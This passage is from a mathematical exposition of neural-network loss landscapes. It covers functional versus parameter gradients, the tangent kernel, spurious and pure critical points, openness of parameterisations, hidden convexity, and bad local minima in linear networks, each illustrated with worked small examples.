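To see that it agrees with Jᵀr, note that S is linear, so S[∂γ_θ/∂θ_k] is the derivative of the network's function with respect to θ_k. Its values on the training inputs form column k of J. Moving S from one side of the inner product to the other gives

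⟨S*r, ∂γ_θ/∂θ_k⟩ = ⟨r, S[∂γ_θ/∂θ_k]⟩ = Σ_i r_i · ∂f_i/∂θ_k,

which is entry k of Jᵀr.

### For a finite list of hidden units

For an ordinary network, γ_θ consists of spikes of height c_j at w_j, and the inner product is only a formal expression. If the base measure λ is spread out, the spikes are not square-integrable. If λ consists of point masses at the hidden units, changing an input weight moves λ, but the formula assumes λ is fixed.

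We can get round this with a narrow block. Suppose w is one-dimensional and replace a spike by a block of width ε and height c/ε, centred at w. Raising c changes the loss at a rate equal to the average of G over the block. Moving the block to the right adds weight at its right edge and removes the same amount at its left edge, so the loss changes at the rate

(c/ε) · (G(w + ε/2) − G(w − ε/2)).

As ε shrinks to zero, the two rates approach G(w) and c times the slope of G at w. In any number of dimensions, the parameter gradient of a finite network is

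∂L/∂c_j = G(w_j) and ∂L/∂w_j = c_j ∇G(w_j).

The Jacobian gives the same result without taking a limit. The column for c_j contains the unit's outputs σ(w_j · x_i), and its inner product with r is G(w_j). The column for w_j contains c_j σ′(w_j · x_i) x_i, and its inner product with r is c_j ∇G(w_j). Ding and colleagues write out these two equations for smooth activation functions and a finite set of examples.

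In the two-point example, G has slope −0.5 for positive w and slope 0.8 for negative w. The formulas give G(1) = −0.5 and 0.5 · (−0.5) = −0.25 for the first unit, and G(−0.5) = −0.4 and 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.32 for the second. These are the four entries we computed from J.

The ReLU, max(0, z), has no derivative at z = 0, as *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) notes in connection with the tangent kernel. G can therefore have a kink wherever w · x_i = 0 for some training input x_i. In the two-point example this happens only at w = 0, where the slope jumps from 0.8 to −0.5. Software usually sets the ReLU's derivative at z = 0 to 0.

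Both derivatives of a unit come from the function c · G(w), whose gradient with respect to (c, w) is (G(w), c∇G(w)). In a review, Bach and Chizat compare hidden units to particles and call this function the mean potential. Each particle moves downhill on the potential, and the particles affect one another only through the residual, which determines G.

*Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent* (Chizat, 2019) derives the two formulas for any model that sums weighted elements from a smoothly parameterised family, not just neural networks. One example is deconvolution, where the aim is to recover the positions and heights of a few sharp pulses from a blurred recording. A pulse's position corresponds to a unit's input weights.

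### What a global optimum requires

The gradient of a finite network depends on G only at the positions of its own hidden units. A global optimum of the convex problem requires much more. **A measure μ over hidden units minimises the unpenalised loss if and only if G(w) = 0 for every w.**

To prove this, let f be the predictions of μ, with residual r, and let f′ be the predictions of any other measure μ′. Expanding the squares gives

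L(μ′) − L(μ) = Σ_i r_i (f′_i − f_i) + ½‖f′ − f‖².

The predictions are linear in the measure, so the first term on the right equals ∫ G(w) d(μ′ − μ)(w). If G is zero everywhere, this term vanishes. The other term is never negative, so no measure has a lower loss than μ. For other differentiable convex losses, convexity gives

L(μ′) − L(μ) ≥ ∫ G(w) d(μ′ − μ)(w),

and the conclusion is the same.

For the other direction, suppose that G(w₀) is not zero for some w₀, and let s be the list of outputs of the unit w₀ on the training inputs. Add this unit with an output weight of size ε and the opposite sign to G(w₀). The squared-error loss changes by

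−ε|G(w₀)| + ½ε²‖s‖²,

which is negative for small ε, so μ was not a minimiser. The best choice, ε = |G(w₀)|/‖s‖², lowers the loss by G(w₀)²/(2‖s‖²). In the two-point example, w₀ = −1 gives a reduction of 0.64/2 = 0.32, which removes the whole error at x = −1. If γ must be square-integrable, we cannot add a single unit, but a narrow block around w₀ has the same effect because G is continuous.

When G is zero everywhere, no combination of hidden units can reduce the remaining error. In the two-point example, this happens only when the fit is perfect, because G(1) and G(−1) are the two entries of r. The same holds for any set of distinct training inputs if the units have biases and the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial, because combinations of such units can produce any list of outputs on those inputs.

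With a total-variation penalty β, the condition allows |G(w)| to be as large as β, which is the earlier test for unused ReLU units. Chizat proves a version for nonnegative measures with a penalty of λ times the total weight. G(w) + λ must then be at least 0 everywhere, and exactly 0 wherever the measure has weight. The inequality is enough where the measure has no weight, because weight can only be added there.

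*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) contrasts optimality conditions of this kind with the much weaker conditions under which gradient descent stops. Even with infinitely many units, the stopping condition applies only where the measure has mass. In an ordinary network with ten hidden units and two-dimensional input weights, the parameter gradient is zero if 30 equations hold, and these involve only the value and slope of G at ten points. The optimality condition applies to the entire plane of possible input weights.

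### ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs

We can write G explicitly in a standard theoretical model. *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) studies ReLU networks without biases that learn to imitate another, fixed ReLU network, called the teacher. The inputs are drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the loss is half the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over that distribution.

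As in the weight-decay argument, each hidden unit is described by a direction of length 1 and a mass c‖w‖. The trained network (the student) has masses s_i and directions w_i, and the teacher has masses t_k and directions v_k.

Here G(u) is the average of r(x) · max(0, u · x). The residual r is a sum of student units minus a sum of teacher units, so we only need the average product of two ReLU units. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between their directions, this average is Φ(ρ)/2π, where

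Φ(ρ) = ρ arcsin ρ + √(1 − ρ²) + πρ/2.

Therefore

2πG(u) = Σ_i s_i Φ(u · w_i) − Σ_k t_k Φ(u · v_k).

Zimmermann and colleagues call the right-hand side the residual, F(u). Their Proposition 7, which they also verified with the proof checker Lean, states that

∂L/∂s_i = F(w_i)/2π and ∇L = s_i ∇F(w_i)/2π,

where the second gradient is taken with respect to w_i along the sphere of unit directions. Since F/2π = G, these are the two formulas for a finite network, with masses in place of output weights.

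For example, suppose the student and the teacher each have one unit of mass 1, and their directions are at right angles. Then Φ(1) = π and Φ(0) = 1, so G is ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34 at the student's direction and about −0.34 at the teacher's. The derivative with respect to the student's mass is positive, so gradient descent shrinks the student's unit. Adding a unit in the teacher's direction would lower the loss just as quickly, but the parameter gradient has no entry for a unit the student doesn't have.

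The same proposition also expresses the loss itself through F. In terms of G,

L = ½(Σ_i s_i G(w_i) − Σ_k t_k G(v_k)).

At a critical point G(w_i) = 0 for every student unit, so the first sum is zero and L = −½ Σ_k t_k G(v_k). If the teacher's masses are positive and the loss is not zero, G must be negative in at least one of the teacher's directions. The student has no unit in that direction, because G is zero at all of its units, and adding one there would lower the loss. Zimmermann and colleagues use F to find out when extra width or a linear skip connection removes such bad minima.

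### How the outputs move during training

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The parameters then follow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) = −Jᵀr. Applying the chain rule again gives the motion of the outputs:

df/dt = J · dθ/dt = −JJᵀr = −Kr.

The matrix K = JJᵀ is the tangent kernel. Each entry is the inner product of the parameter gradients of the predictions at two training inputs, so it measures how much an update that corrects one prediction also changes the other. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced this kernel to study training in function space, where the loss is convex. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) gives the same derivation for a loss averaged over a distribution of inputs.

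In the two-point example no parameter affects both outputs, so K is diagonal. Its entries are 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 and 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41, and the outputs move at the rates

df/dt = (1.25 · 0.5, 0.41 · 0.8) = (0.625, 0.328).

Following the functional gradient directly would move the outputs at the rates −r = (0.5, 0.8), fastest where the error is largest. Under gradient flow on the parameters, the prediction at x = −1 moves about half as fast as the other, despite its larger error, because the unit that produces it has smaller weights.

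The kernel also determines how the output changes at inputs outside the training set. At any input x, the output changes at the rate −Σ_i K(x, x_i) r_i. At x = 2, for example, K(2, 1) = 2.5 and K(2, −1) = 0, so the output rises at the rate 1.25. This is twice the rate at x = 1, as expected for a network without biases.

Since r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, the loss changes at the rate

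dL/dt = rᵀ · df/dt = −rᵀKr = −‖Jᵀr‖² = −‖∇L(θ)‖².

In the example, rᵀKr = 1.25 · 0.25 + 0.41 · 0.64 = 0.5749. The squared entries of the parameter gradient have the same sum, 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.16 + 0.1024 = 0.5749. A gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.0565, close to the predicted 0.1 · 0.5749 ≈ 0.0575. The step brings the outputs to about 0.564 and 0.234, while the kernel approximation gives 0.5625 and 0.2328.

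The loss never rises under gradient flow, because rᵀKr is a squared length and cannot be negative. If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some μ > 0, then dL/dt ≤ −2μL, so the loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2μt). Jacot and colleagues show that with a fixed positive-definite kernel, training on a convex loss leads to a global minimum. A model that is linear in its parameters has a fixed kernel, but in an ordinary network K changes with the weights.

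Robin and colleagues point out that such an eigenvalue bound is impossible when there are fewer parameters than training examples. The rank of K is then less than its number of rows, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero. They show that a lower bound on rᵀKr/‖r‖², which measures K only in the direction of the current residual r, can be enough.

**If the functional gradient is zero, the parameter gradient is zero too**, for every architecture and every choice of weights. When r = 0, Jᵀr = 0 for any J. The parameter gradient is also zero if G is zero everywhere, even if some error remains that no hidden unit could reduce, because then G(w_j) and c_j ∇G(w_j) are zero for every unit. Gradient descent therefore never moves away from a function that is optimal among all functions. Sonoda and colleagues observe that the converse is false, so gradient descent can also stop at a worse function.

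## Why can the parameter gradient vanish when the fit is not optimal?

The parameter gradient Jᵀr can be zero while the residual r is not:

Jᵀr = 0 with r ≠ 0.

When the parameter gradient vanishes, the residual is orthogonal to every column of the Jacobian J, and so to the whole tangent space. The predictions are still wrong, but no small change to the parameters reduces the error to first order.

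The parameter gradient can vanish at a suboptimal fit only if the rank of J is lower than the number of predictions. Otherwise the columns of J span the whole space of predictions, and only r = 0 is orthogonal to all of them. The rank is always lower if the network has fewer parameters than predictions. With more parameters, it can still be lower at some settings of the weights, for instance when several hidden units respond to the same inputs and none responds to the remaining inputs.

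### A stuck network with two hidden units

Give both hidden units of the two-point network an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 0.5. Both are active at x = 1 and neither is active at x = −1, so the outputs are f(1) = 1 and f(−1) = 0. Both targets are 1, which makes the residual (0, −1) and the loss ½. The Jacobian is:

| | c₁ | w₁ | c₂ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
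| f(−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With f(1) on the horizontal axis and f(−1) on the vertical axis, the tangent space is horizontal and the residual is vertical, so all four partial derivatives are zero.

This point is a local minimum and not a saddle. If we change each parameter by less than 1, both input weights stay positive, so f(−1) remains exactly 0 and the loss is

½(f(1) − 1)² + ½ ≥ ½.

Two units can reach loss 0, with w = (1, −1) and c = (1, 1), so the local minimum is bad.

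The first variation shows what is missing. Here

G(w) = 0 · max(0, w) − 1 · max(0, −w) = −max(0, −w).

G and its slope are both zero for positive w, where the two units are. For negative w, G(w) = −|w|. A new unit with input weight −1 would lower the loss, and with an output weight of 1 it would remove the whole error. But the parameter gradient depends on G only at the existing units.

The network could get from the stuck point to a perfect fit without the loss rising. First, we shift output weight from the second unit to the first until c = (1, 0), which keeps the function at max(0, x). The second unit now contributes nothing, so we can move its input weight from 1 to −1 without changing the function. Finally, we raise its output weight from 0 to 1, and the loss falls to 0. Gradient descent does not take this route, because the gradient is zero until w₂ becomes negative.

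Just before the final stage, the weights are w = (1, −1) and c = (1, 0). The network computes the same function here as at the stuck point, but the derivative with respect to c₂ is G(−1) = −1, so gradient descent would improve the fit. The function alone therefore does not explain why training stops at the stuck point.

### Pure and spurious critical points

Trager and colleagues use this distinction to classify critical points. A critical point of the parameter loss is pure if the function it represents is also a critical point of the loss restricted to the function set. Otherwise it is spurious, and the parameterisation alone causes it. This use of "spurious" is narrower than in "spurious local minimum", the common name for any bad local minimum.

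The stuck point is spurious. Two hidden units can produce any pair of outputs (f(1), f(−1)), and without biases this pair determines the function everywhere, so the set of functions is the whole plane. The loss is convex on this plane, and its only critical point is (1, 1). The stuck weights give (1, 0), where raising f(−1) would lower the loss, but no small change to those weights raises f(−1).

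The parameter gradient can vanish at the stuck point because J has rank 1 there, while the function set has dimension 2. Trager and colleagues show that a critical point must be pure if the derivative of the parameterisation has rank equal to the dimension of the function set, because small parameter changes then produce every small change of function to first order. They also point out that if the function set is convex and the loss is smooth and convex, every critical point is either a global minimum or spurious.

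To get a pure example, remove one of the two units and change the target at x = −1 from 1 to 2. A single unit can reach only the two axes of the output plane. On the horizontal axis, where f(−1) = 0, the loss is

½(f(1) − 1)² + 2,

with its minimum of 2 at the outputs (1, 0). On the vertical axis the loss is ½ + ½(f(−1) − 2)², with its minimum of ½ at (0, 2). The second is the global minimum and the first is a bad local minimum. (With both targets equal to 1, the two minima would tie.)

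At c = w = 1 the Jacobian has rank 1, which matches the dimension of the function set, a line near (1, 0). The residual (0, −2) is perpendicular to this line, so the parameter gradient is zero. The network can move from one axis to the other only through the zero function, where the loss is 2.5. Every pair of weights with w > 0 and cw = 1 gives the outputs (1, 0), and all these pairs are critical because (1, 0) is a pure critical point.

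A second hidden unit lets the network reach the whole plane, so this pure minimum disappears. But if both units have positive input weights, training can still get stuck at (1, 0), now because of the parameterisation. For larger networks, Zimmermann and colleagues construct a bad minimum that persists at any width if all output weights are positive, but *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) reports that extra units destabilise many of the bad minima found at the smallest sufficient width.

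A function set does not need a crossing to have a pure bad minimum. It can simply be curved, and whether this matters depends on the target. Trager and colleagues illustrate this with the distance from a target to an ellipse. For example, take the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1 and the target (0, 0.5). The squared distance from the target to a point on the ellipse at height y is

4(1 − y²) + (y − 0.5)² = 4.25 − y − 3y².

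The distance from the target to a point on the ellipse has a local minimum at each end of the range from y = −1 to y = 1. The top of the ellipse is 0.5 from the target and the bottom is 1.5 from it, so the bottom is a bad local minimum. On a circle of radius 1, the bottom would instead be the farthest point from the same target.

Sonoda and colleagues explain the vanishing gradient with a similar picture, drawing the networks of a fixed size as a curve in the space of coefficient functions. Gradient descent follows the projection of the functional gradient onto the tangent of this curve. It stops where the projection is zero, and they conclude that the network is then a local optimum. The picture fits the single-unit example, but it leaves out saddles and the stuck point with two units, where the parameters can produce fewer small changes than the function set contains.

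Many spurious critical points are saddles and cause little trouble. Trager and colleagues show that a critical point θ is a saddle if parameters arbitrarily close to it compute the same function but are not critical. If θ were a local minimum, those nearby parameters would share the lowest loss in the neighbourhood, so they would also be local minima and hence critical. The same argument rules out a local maximum.

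The route out of the stuck point passes through such a saddle at w = (1, 0) and c = (1, 0), where all four partial derivatives are zero. Moving w₂ slightly below zero leaves the function unchanged but makes the derivative with respect to c₂ nonzero. For a small positive t, setting c₂ = t and w₂ = −t gives f(−1) = t² and lowers the loss, while setting both to −t gives f(−1) = −t² and raises it. The test does not apply to the stuck point itself, because both input weights stay positive at all nearby parameters, so any nearby parameters that give the same function are also critical points.

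Trager and colleagues prove that linear networks with a smooth convex loss have no spurious bad local minima. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) also notes this.

### Which local minima a parameterisation can add

The same questions arise whenever we change variables in an optimisation problem. In *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2024) ask which properties of the map from parameters to functions guarantee that stationary points and local minima in parameter space map to stationary points and local minima in function space, whatever the loss.

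A parameter setting has the same loss as the function it produces, so it is a global minimum if and only if that function has the lowest loss of any function the network can produce.

If a function is a local minimum on the function set, every parameter setting that produces it is also a local minimum, because a continuous map takes nearby parameters to nearby functions. So no continuous reparameterisation of the same function set can remove a pure bad minimum like the one in the single-unit example.

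In the other direction the correspondence can fail badly. Levin and colleagues give an example with a single parameter t, which traces the plane curve

x₁ = t² − 1, x₂ = t(t² − 1).

The curve forms a loop that crosses itself at the origin, which it passes at t = −1 and again at t = 1. The loss is −x₁ − x₂, which is linear and therefore convex. As a function of t, the loss and its derivative are

g(t) = −(t − 1)(t + 1)² and g′(t) = −(t + 1)(3t − 1).

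At t = −1 the derivative is zero and the second derivative is 4, so this is a local minimum. (Levin and colleagues print t = 1, but their formulas give t = −1.) At t = 1 the curve passes through the origin again, but the derivative there is −4, so the origin is not even a stationary point of the loss on the curve. The loss falls without limit as t grows.

The curve passes through the origin twice. At t = −1 it runs in the direction (−1, 1), along which x₁ + x₂ does not change. At t = 1 it runs in the direction (1, 1), along which the loss falls. Small changes to t around −1 reach only the first branch, so they do not produce this decrease. The failure comes from the crossing and not from a parameter that stops having an effect, since the curve's velocity is never zero.

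Levin and colleagues prove that openness is the exact condition for avoiding this. A parameterisation is open at θ if every neighbourhood of θ, however small, produces all the functions in the function set that are close enough to θ's function. If it is open at θ and θ is a local minimum, no nearby function has a lower loss, because parameters near θ would produce that function. If it is not open at θ, some smooth loss has a local minimum at θ but not at θ's function. The two-unit network is not open at the stuck point, because no nearby weights produce the outputs (1, ε) for any nonzero ε.

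The map from parameters to functions can be open even when several sets of parameters give the same function. *Learning Deep Models* (Nouiehed and Razaviyayn, 2018), which earlier used openness to transfer local minima, considers the loss (w² − 1)². With z = w² it becomes (z − 1)², which is convex for z ≥ 0. The map from w to z is two-to-one but open onto its range, so the local minima at w = 1 and w = −1 must both be global. There is still a spurious critical point at w = 0, where the gradient in w vanishes even though the loss as a function of z has slope −2. This point is a local maximum in w, so it does not trap training.

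For critical points in general, the condition is stricter, and the derivative of the parameterisation must produce every direction in which one can move within the function set. Levin and colleagues observe that this is impossible wherever those directions do not form a linear space. Where two lines cross, for example, one can move along either line, but the derivative of a smooth parameterisation can produce only a single linear space of directions. At a function where this happens, some linear loss always has a spurious critical point.

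The openness theorem also applies to neural networks. Earlier work had shown that the map from weights to functions is not open for any non-constant activation function that is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its slope is bounded. All the common activation functions meet these conditions. The theorem then implies that some smooth loss has a local minimum in the weights that is not a local minimum in function space. It does not guarantee that this loss is the squared error on a real dataset, but for ReLU networks, the stuck point is such a minimum for squared error on only two data points.

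### Close functions with distant parameters

Inverse stability is a quantitative version of openness that measures how far the parameters must move to produce a given small change in the function. Petersen and colleagues show that this distance has no bound if we measure the change by the largest difference in output. For example, two ReLU units with biases can form a ramp that climbs to a height of 1/k with slope k². As k grows, this function approaches zero everywhere, but its weights must grow without limit to produce the steeper slope.

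Petersen and colleagues suggest that this could slow training even without bad local minima. The loss can be close to its lowest value while the weights are far from the best ones, and a small error usually leads to small gradient steps.

Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs therefore compare slopes as well as outputs in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation* (2019). This excludes the steep ramp, but inverse stability still fails. One of their examples has two hidden units with identical input weights, as at the stuck point. To change the function even slightly in another direction, one unit has to turn towards that direction. In the two-point example, the outputs (1, ε) require a negative input weight, so one of the two weights must move by more than 1 even if ε is a millionth.

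Another of their examples needs only one hidden unit and two-dimensional inputs. The first training input lies in the wedge x₂ > |x₁| and has target 0, and the second lies in the wedge x₁ > |x₂| and has target 1. The unit has input weights (−1, 0) and output weight 0, so the network outputs zero and its loss is ½. If we change each weight by less than ½, the input weight vector turns by less than 45 degrees, and the unit stays inactive at the second input. The network still outputs zero there, so the loss can't fall below ½ and this is a local minimum.

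The function (1/k) · max(0, x₁ − x₂) fits better than the zero function. It is zero at the first input and positive at the second, and making k large brings both its output and its slope as close as we like to zero. A single unit can compute it, but only with input weights that point in a very different direction from the current ones. Because the current output weight is zero, the direction of the input weights does not affect the current function, but it does determine which functions small parameter changes can reach.

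Berner and colleagues then restrict the parameters to rule out these failures. For each unit, the largest input weight and the largest output weight must have the same magnitude, and no two units may have input weight vectors that point in the same direction. They also add two constant inputs, 1 and −1, with positive weights, to rule out units that point in opposite directions and nearly cancel. With one extra hidden unit, the restricted network can still represent every function the original could.

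Under these restrictions, if a function's slope differs from the current function's by at most δ, some parameters within 4√δ of the current ones produce it. A local minimum that is the best point within distance r in parameter space is therefore the best function within distance r²/16 in function space. For example, a radius of 0.1 in parameter space gives a radius of only 0.000625 in function space.

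Such a function can still be a pure bad minimum, but a second theorem limits how bad it can be. Suppose that the function f* is the best one within a radius ρ, and let g be a better function further away. Move a distance ρ/2 from f* towards g. By convexity, the loss of this mixture is lower than that of f* by at least a fraction λ = ρ/(2‖g − f*‖) of the gap L(f*) − L(g). The architecture may be unable to compute the mixture, but suppose that it can compute a function within η ≤ ρ/2 of it. This function is still within ρ of f*, so its loss is no lower than L(f*). If the loss changes by at most κ times the distance between two functions, it follows that λ times the gap is at most κη, and so

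L(f*) − L(g) ≤ 2κη‖g − f*‖/ρ.

A network that approximates mixtures well has a small η, so its local minima are nearly optimal if their radius is not too small. But the radius may shrink as the network grows, and the bound then gives no guarantee. Another problem is that ordinary training could drive two units towards the same direction, at the edge of the set the restrictions permit. Berner and colleagues propose penalising imbalance and parallel weights during training, but do not test this.

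So a vanishing gradient is weak evidence of a good fit. Makridakis uses the value of the loss instead. If the loss is stable, meaning it can be consistently small only near the true solution, then a low value shows that a local minimum is good.

### When a change of variables hides a convex problem

For some non-convex problems, every critical point is a global minimum because the problem is a convex one in different variables. Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, define this property precisely. In the notation used here, let φ be the map from the parameters θ to the new variables u. The problem has hidden convexity if

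- the image of φ is a convex set and the loss is convex on it;
- φ is invertible, so each u comes from exactly one θ;
- for some μ > 0, ‖φ(θ) − φ(θ′)‖ ≥ μ‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

Under the last condition, the inverse stretches distances by a factor of at most 1/μ. Where φ is differentiable, its Jacobian J is then square and invertible. If the parameter gradient Jᵀ∇ℓ(u) is zero, ∇ℓ(u) is zero too, and u is a global minimum because ℓ is convex. A similar argument applies to points on the boundary of the permitted set.

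The conditions also limit how flat the loss can be away from the optimum. If no two points of the image are further apart than D, convexity gives

L(θ) − L* ≤ ‖∇ℓ(u)‖ · D ≤ (D/μ) · ‖∇L(θ)‖,

where L* is the lowest loss. The second step uses the bound on the inverse. A small parameter gradient then guarantees a nearly optimal loss, which is exactly what fails at the stuck point.

The parameter gradient can vanish away from the optimum even when an invertible map makes the problem convex, if the slope of the inverse map is unbounded. Fatkhullin and colleagues consider minimizing cos x for x between 0 and 2π. The map u = cos(x/2) is invertible on this interval, and cos x = 2u² − 1 is convex in u. At x = 0, cos x is at its maximum, but its derivative with respect to x is zero. Its derivative with respect to u is 4 there, but du/dx is zero, so the product is zero. Cutting a small piece off each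 end of the interval removes the problem.

Even when all three conditions hold, training can be very slow. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a function with hidden convexity and a single minimum. From a certain starting point on this function, any descent method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the dimension to reduce the loss by 75%. This is consistent with the bound above because μ can be tiny.

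Problems with hidden convexity occur in control, reinforcement learning and revenue management. The map to the convex problem is often unknown or too hard to compute, so that problem can't be solved directly, but gradient methods on the original variables still reach a global optimum. Fatkhullin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity*, extend this result to problems with constraints. The same map must make both the objective and the constraint convex. If each needs its own map, the problem is NP-hard in general, because a constraint involving cos(2πy) can require y to be a whole number.

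Ordinary networks do not meet this definition. Swapping two different hidden units changes θ but not the function, so the map from parameters to functions is not invertible.

The 2025 paper requires invertibility only in a neighbourhood of each point, which excludes distant copies. Even this weaker condition fails where two units are identical, as they are at the stuck point. Moving their weights apart by v and −v, or by −v and v, gives two different parameter settings that compute the same function, because they differ only by swapping the two units. Every neighbourhood of the point, however small, contains such pairs. In ReLU networks, the condition fails wherever a unit has nonzero weights, because we can rescale those weights without changing the function.

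Sorting the units by their input weights would leave only one copy of each network, but the inverse would still be unbounded. Take two units with equal output weights c, a smooth activation function and input weights w − δ and w + δ. Their sum is

cσ((w − δ)x) + cσ((w + δ)x) ≈ 2cσ(wx) + cδ²x²σ″(wx).

Moving the weights apart by an amount proportional to δ therefore changes the function only in proportion to δ², so no fixed μ > 0 satisfies the third condition for small δ.

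The convex-image requirement usually fails too, because the set of functions that a network with biases and a common activation function can represent is not convex. Both papers on hidden convexity nevertheless list neural-network training among its applications. It qualifies in a looser sense, because a wide enough ReLU network with weight decay has the same lowest loss as a convex problem. But no invertible map with a bounded inverse connects the network's weights to the variables of that problem, so a zero gradient in the weights does not imply a global minimum.

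## Which bad minima do linear networks have, and why?

A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no activation function in between:

f(x) = W_h ⋯ W₂W₁x.

The product W = W_h ⋯ W₁ determines the function, and the loss ℓ(W) is convex in the entries of W. Bad minima can therefore come only from the factorisation, because the product is not linear in its factors, or from a limit on the rank of W, the number of independent directions in its output. If r is the smallest layer width, counting the input and the output, the function set consists of all matrices of rank at most r.

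Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that squared error has no bad local minima in linear networks with one hidden layer. Kawaguchi extended the result to deeper networks in 2016. In 2017 Laurent and von Brecht proved the same for other convex losses, provided that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. Trager and colleagues explain all three results by distinguishing pure critical points, which come from the set of functions the network can represent, from spurious ones, which come only from the parameterisation.

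### The saddle of the slope loss

The smallest example is again f(x) = abx with the loss ½(ab − 1)². At (0, 0) the parameter gradient is zero, but the derivative of ½(s − 1)² with respect to the slope s = ab is −1. The network can represent every slope, so this critical point is spurious.

The Hessian of the loss has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries 2ab − 1. At the origin, the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are −1, so the eigenvalues are +1, along a = −b, and −1, along a = b. The origin is therefore a strict saddle, which is a saddle with a direction of negative curvature.

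The point (0, ε) also has slope 0, but the derivative of the loss with respect to a is −ε there. So some weights arbitrarily close to the origin compute the same function and have a nonzero gradient, which rules out a local minimum at the origin.

*On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) works through the same example and shows that gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. The weights therefore move along a hyperbola, unless a² = b² at the start.

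A third weight makes the saddle flatter. Near the origin, ½(abc − 1)² is approximately ½ − abc, so all second derivatives are zero there and the loss falls only in proportion to the cube of the distance. The origin is still a saddle, but the Hessian is no longer enough to show this.

### Why the factorisation adds no bad minima

For a smooth convex loss, every bad local minimum of a linear network is pure. The proof is short for one hidden layer. Let W = W₂W₁, and let M be the functional gradient, the matrix of derivatives of ℓ with respect to the entries of W. The chain rule gives the parameter gradients

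MW₁ᵀ for W₂ and W₂ᵀM for W₁.

Suppose that both are zero although M is not, and that W has rank less than r. The hidden layer has at least r units, so W₁ and W₂ cannot both have a rank equal to its width, because their product would then have that rank too. This leaves two cases:

- Some combination of hidden units is zero for every input, so uᵀW₁ = 0 for some u ≠ 0. Adding εpuᵀ to W₂ leaves the product unchanged, but the gradient for W₁ becomes εupᵀM. This is nonzero for a suitable p.
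- The output ignores some direction v in the hidden layer, so W₂v = 0. Adding εvqᵀ to W₁ leaves the product unchanged, but the gradient for W₂ becomes εMqvᵀ. This is nonzero for a suitable q.

Either way, some weights arbitrarily close to the original ones give the same function but have a nonzero gradient, so the critical point is a saddle. Trager and colleagues repeat this step layer by layer for deeper networks.

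If M is zero, W is a global minimum because ℓ is convex. A bad local minimum must therefore have rank exactly r. At such a point, small changes to the factors produce, to first order, every small change of W within the function set, so the critical point is pure. So a linear network has bad local minima if and only if the loss has them on the matrices of rank at most r.

If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the set of matrices the network can represent contains every matrix of the right shape, so it is convex. No smooth convex loss, including cross-entropy and squared error, then has a bad local minimum, however many layers the network has. For a network with a single output, Trager and colleagues prove the stronger result that every critical point either computes the zero function or is a global minimum.

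The minima can still form separate pieces. In the slope example, they lie on the two branches of the hyperbola ab = 1. In general, if k hidden layers have the smallest width r, the weights that produce a given matrix of rank r form 2ᵏ disconnected pieces. All the pieces have the same loss, so it does not matter which one training reaches.

### Squared error with a narrow layer

With a narrower hidden layer, the set of functions the network can represent is no longer convex, as in the earlier example of copying two inputs through one hidden unit. Squared error still has no bad local minima here, for a reason specific to this loss.

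Put the training inputs in the columns of X and the targets in the columns of Y. If the inputs span the whole input space, P = (XXᵀ)^(1/2) is invertible, and

‖WX − Y‖² = ‖WP − Q‖² + constant, with Q = YXᵀP⁻¹.

Multiplying W by P does not change its rank, so training amounts to finding the matrix of rank at most r that is closest to Q. The singular value decomposition of Q is a sum of perpendicular rank-one pieces whose sizes are the singular values. By an extension of the Eckart–Young theorem, each critical point of rank r is the sum of r of these pieces. Its squared distance to Q is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values.

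Take a single hidden unit and Q = diag(3, 2, 1), the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The three critical points of rank 1 are:

| Matrix | Squared distance to Q | Directions in which the distance curves down |
|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 0, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| diag(0, 2, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| diag(0, 0, 1) | 13 | 2 |

We can leave the second one by rotating the piece it keeps towards the larger one. Let u = (sin α, cos α, 0) and use the matrix (2 + sin²α)uuᵀ, which has rank 1 for every α. Its squared distance to Q is

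14 − (2 + sin²α)²,

which falls steadily from 10 to 5 as α goes from 0 to 90 degrees. The same rotation works whenever a critical point keeps a smaller piece and drops a larger one. If Q has m distinct positive singular values, there are C(m, r) critical points of rank r, and only the one that keeps the r largest pieces is a local minimum. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) surveys such results and identifies the critical points by lists of ones and zeros, for the singular values that they keep and drop.

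Lejay and colleagues give another proof, based on what they call the critical thalweg, or valley floor. A product matrix lies on it if no linear mixing of the inputs before the first layer would lower the loss. All critical points lie on it, because the first layer could already do any such mixing. They construct a path from each critical point that is not a global minimum to one that is, and the loss never rises along this path. They assume only that the inputs span the input space, as does the argument above.

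They also ran gradient descent for 2,000 steps on networks with 200 hidden units and averaged the results over 50 runs. The product matrix ended close to the valley floor, and the loss was still falling slowly. No run stopped at a critical point other than a global minimum.

### Other convex losses with a narrow layer

The guarantee for squared error is easily lost when the loss changes. Trager and colleagues consider 3×3 matrices of rank 1, for which the squared distance to almost any target has three critical points, only one of which is a local minimum. A linear change of coordinates on the nine entries turns the squared distance into a different convex quadratic loss. For almost every such change, the equations for a critical point have 39 complex solutions, and the number that are real depends on the target.

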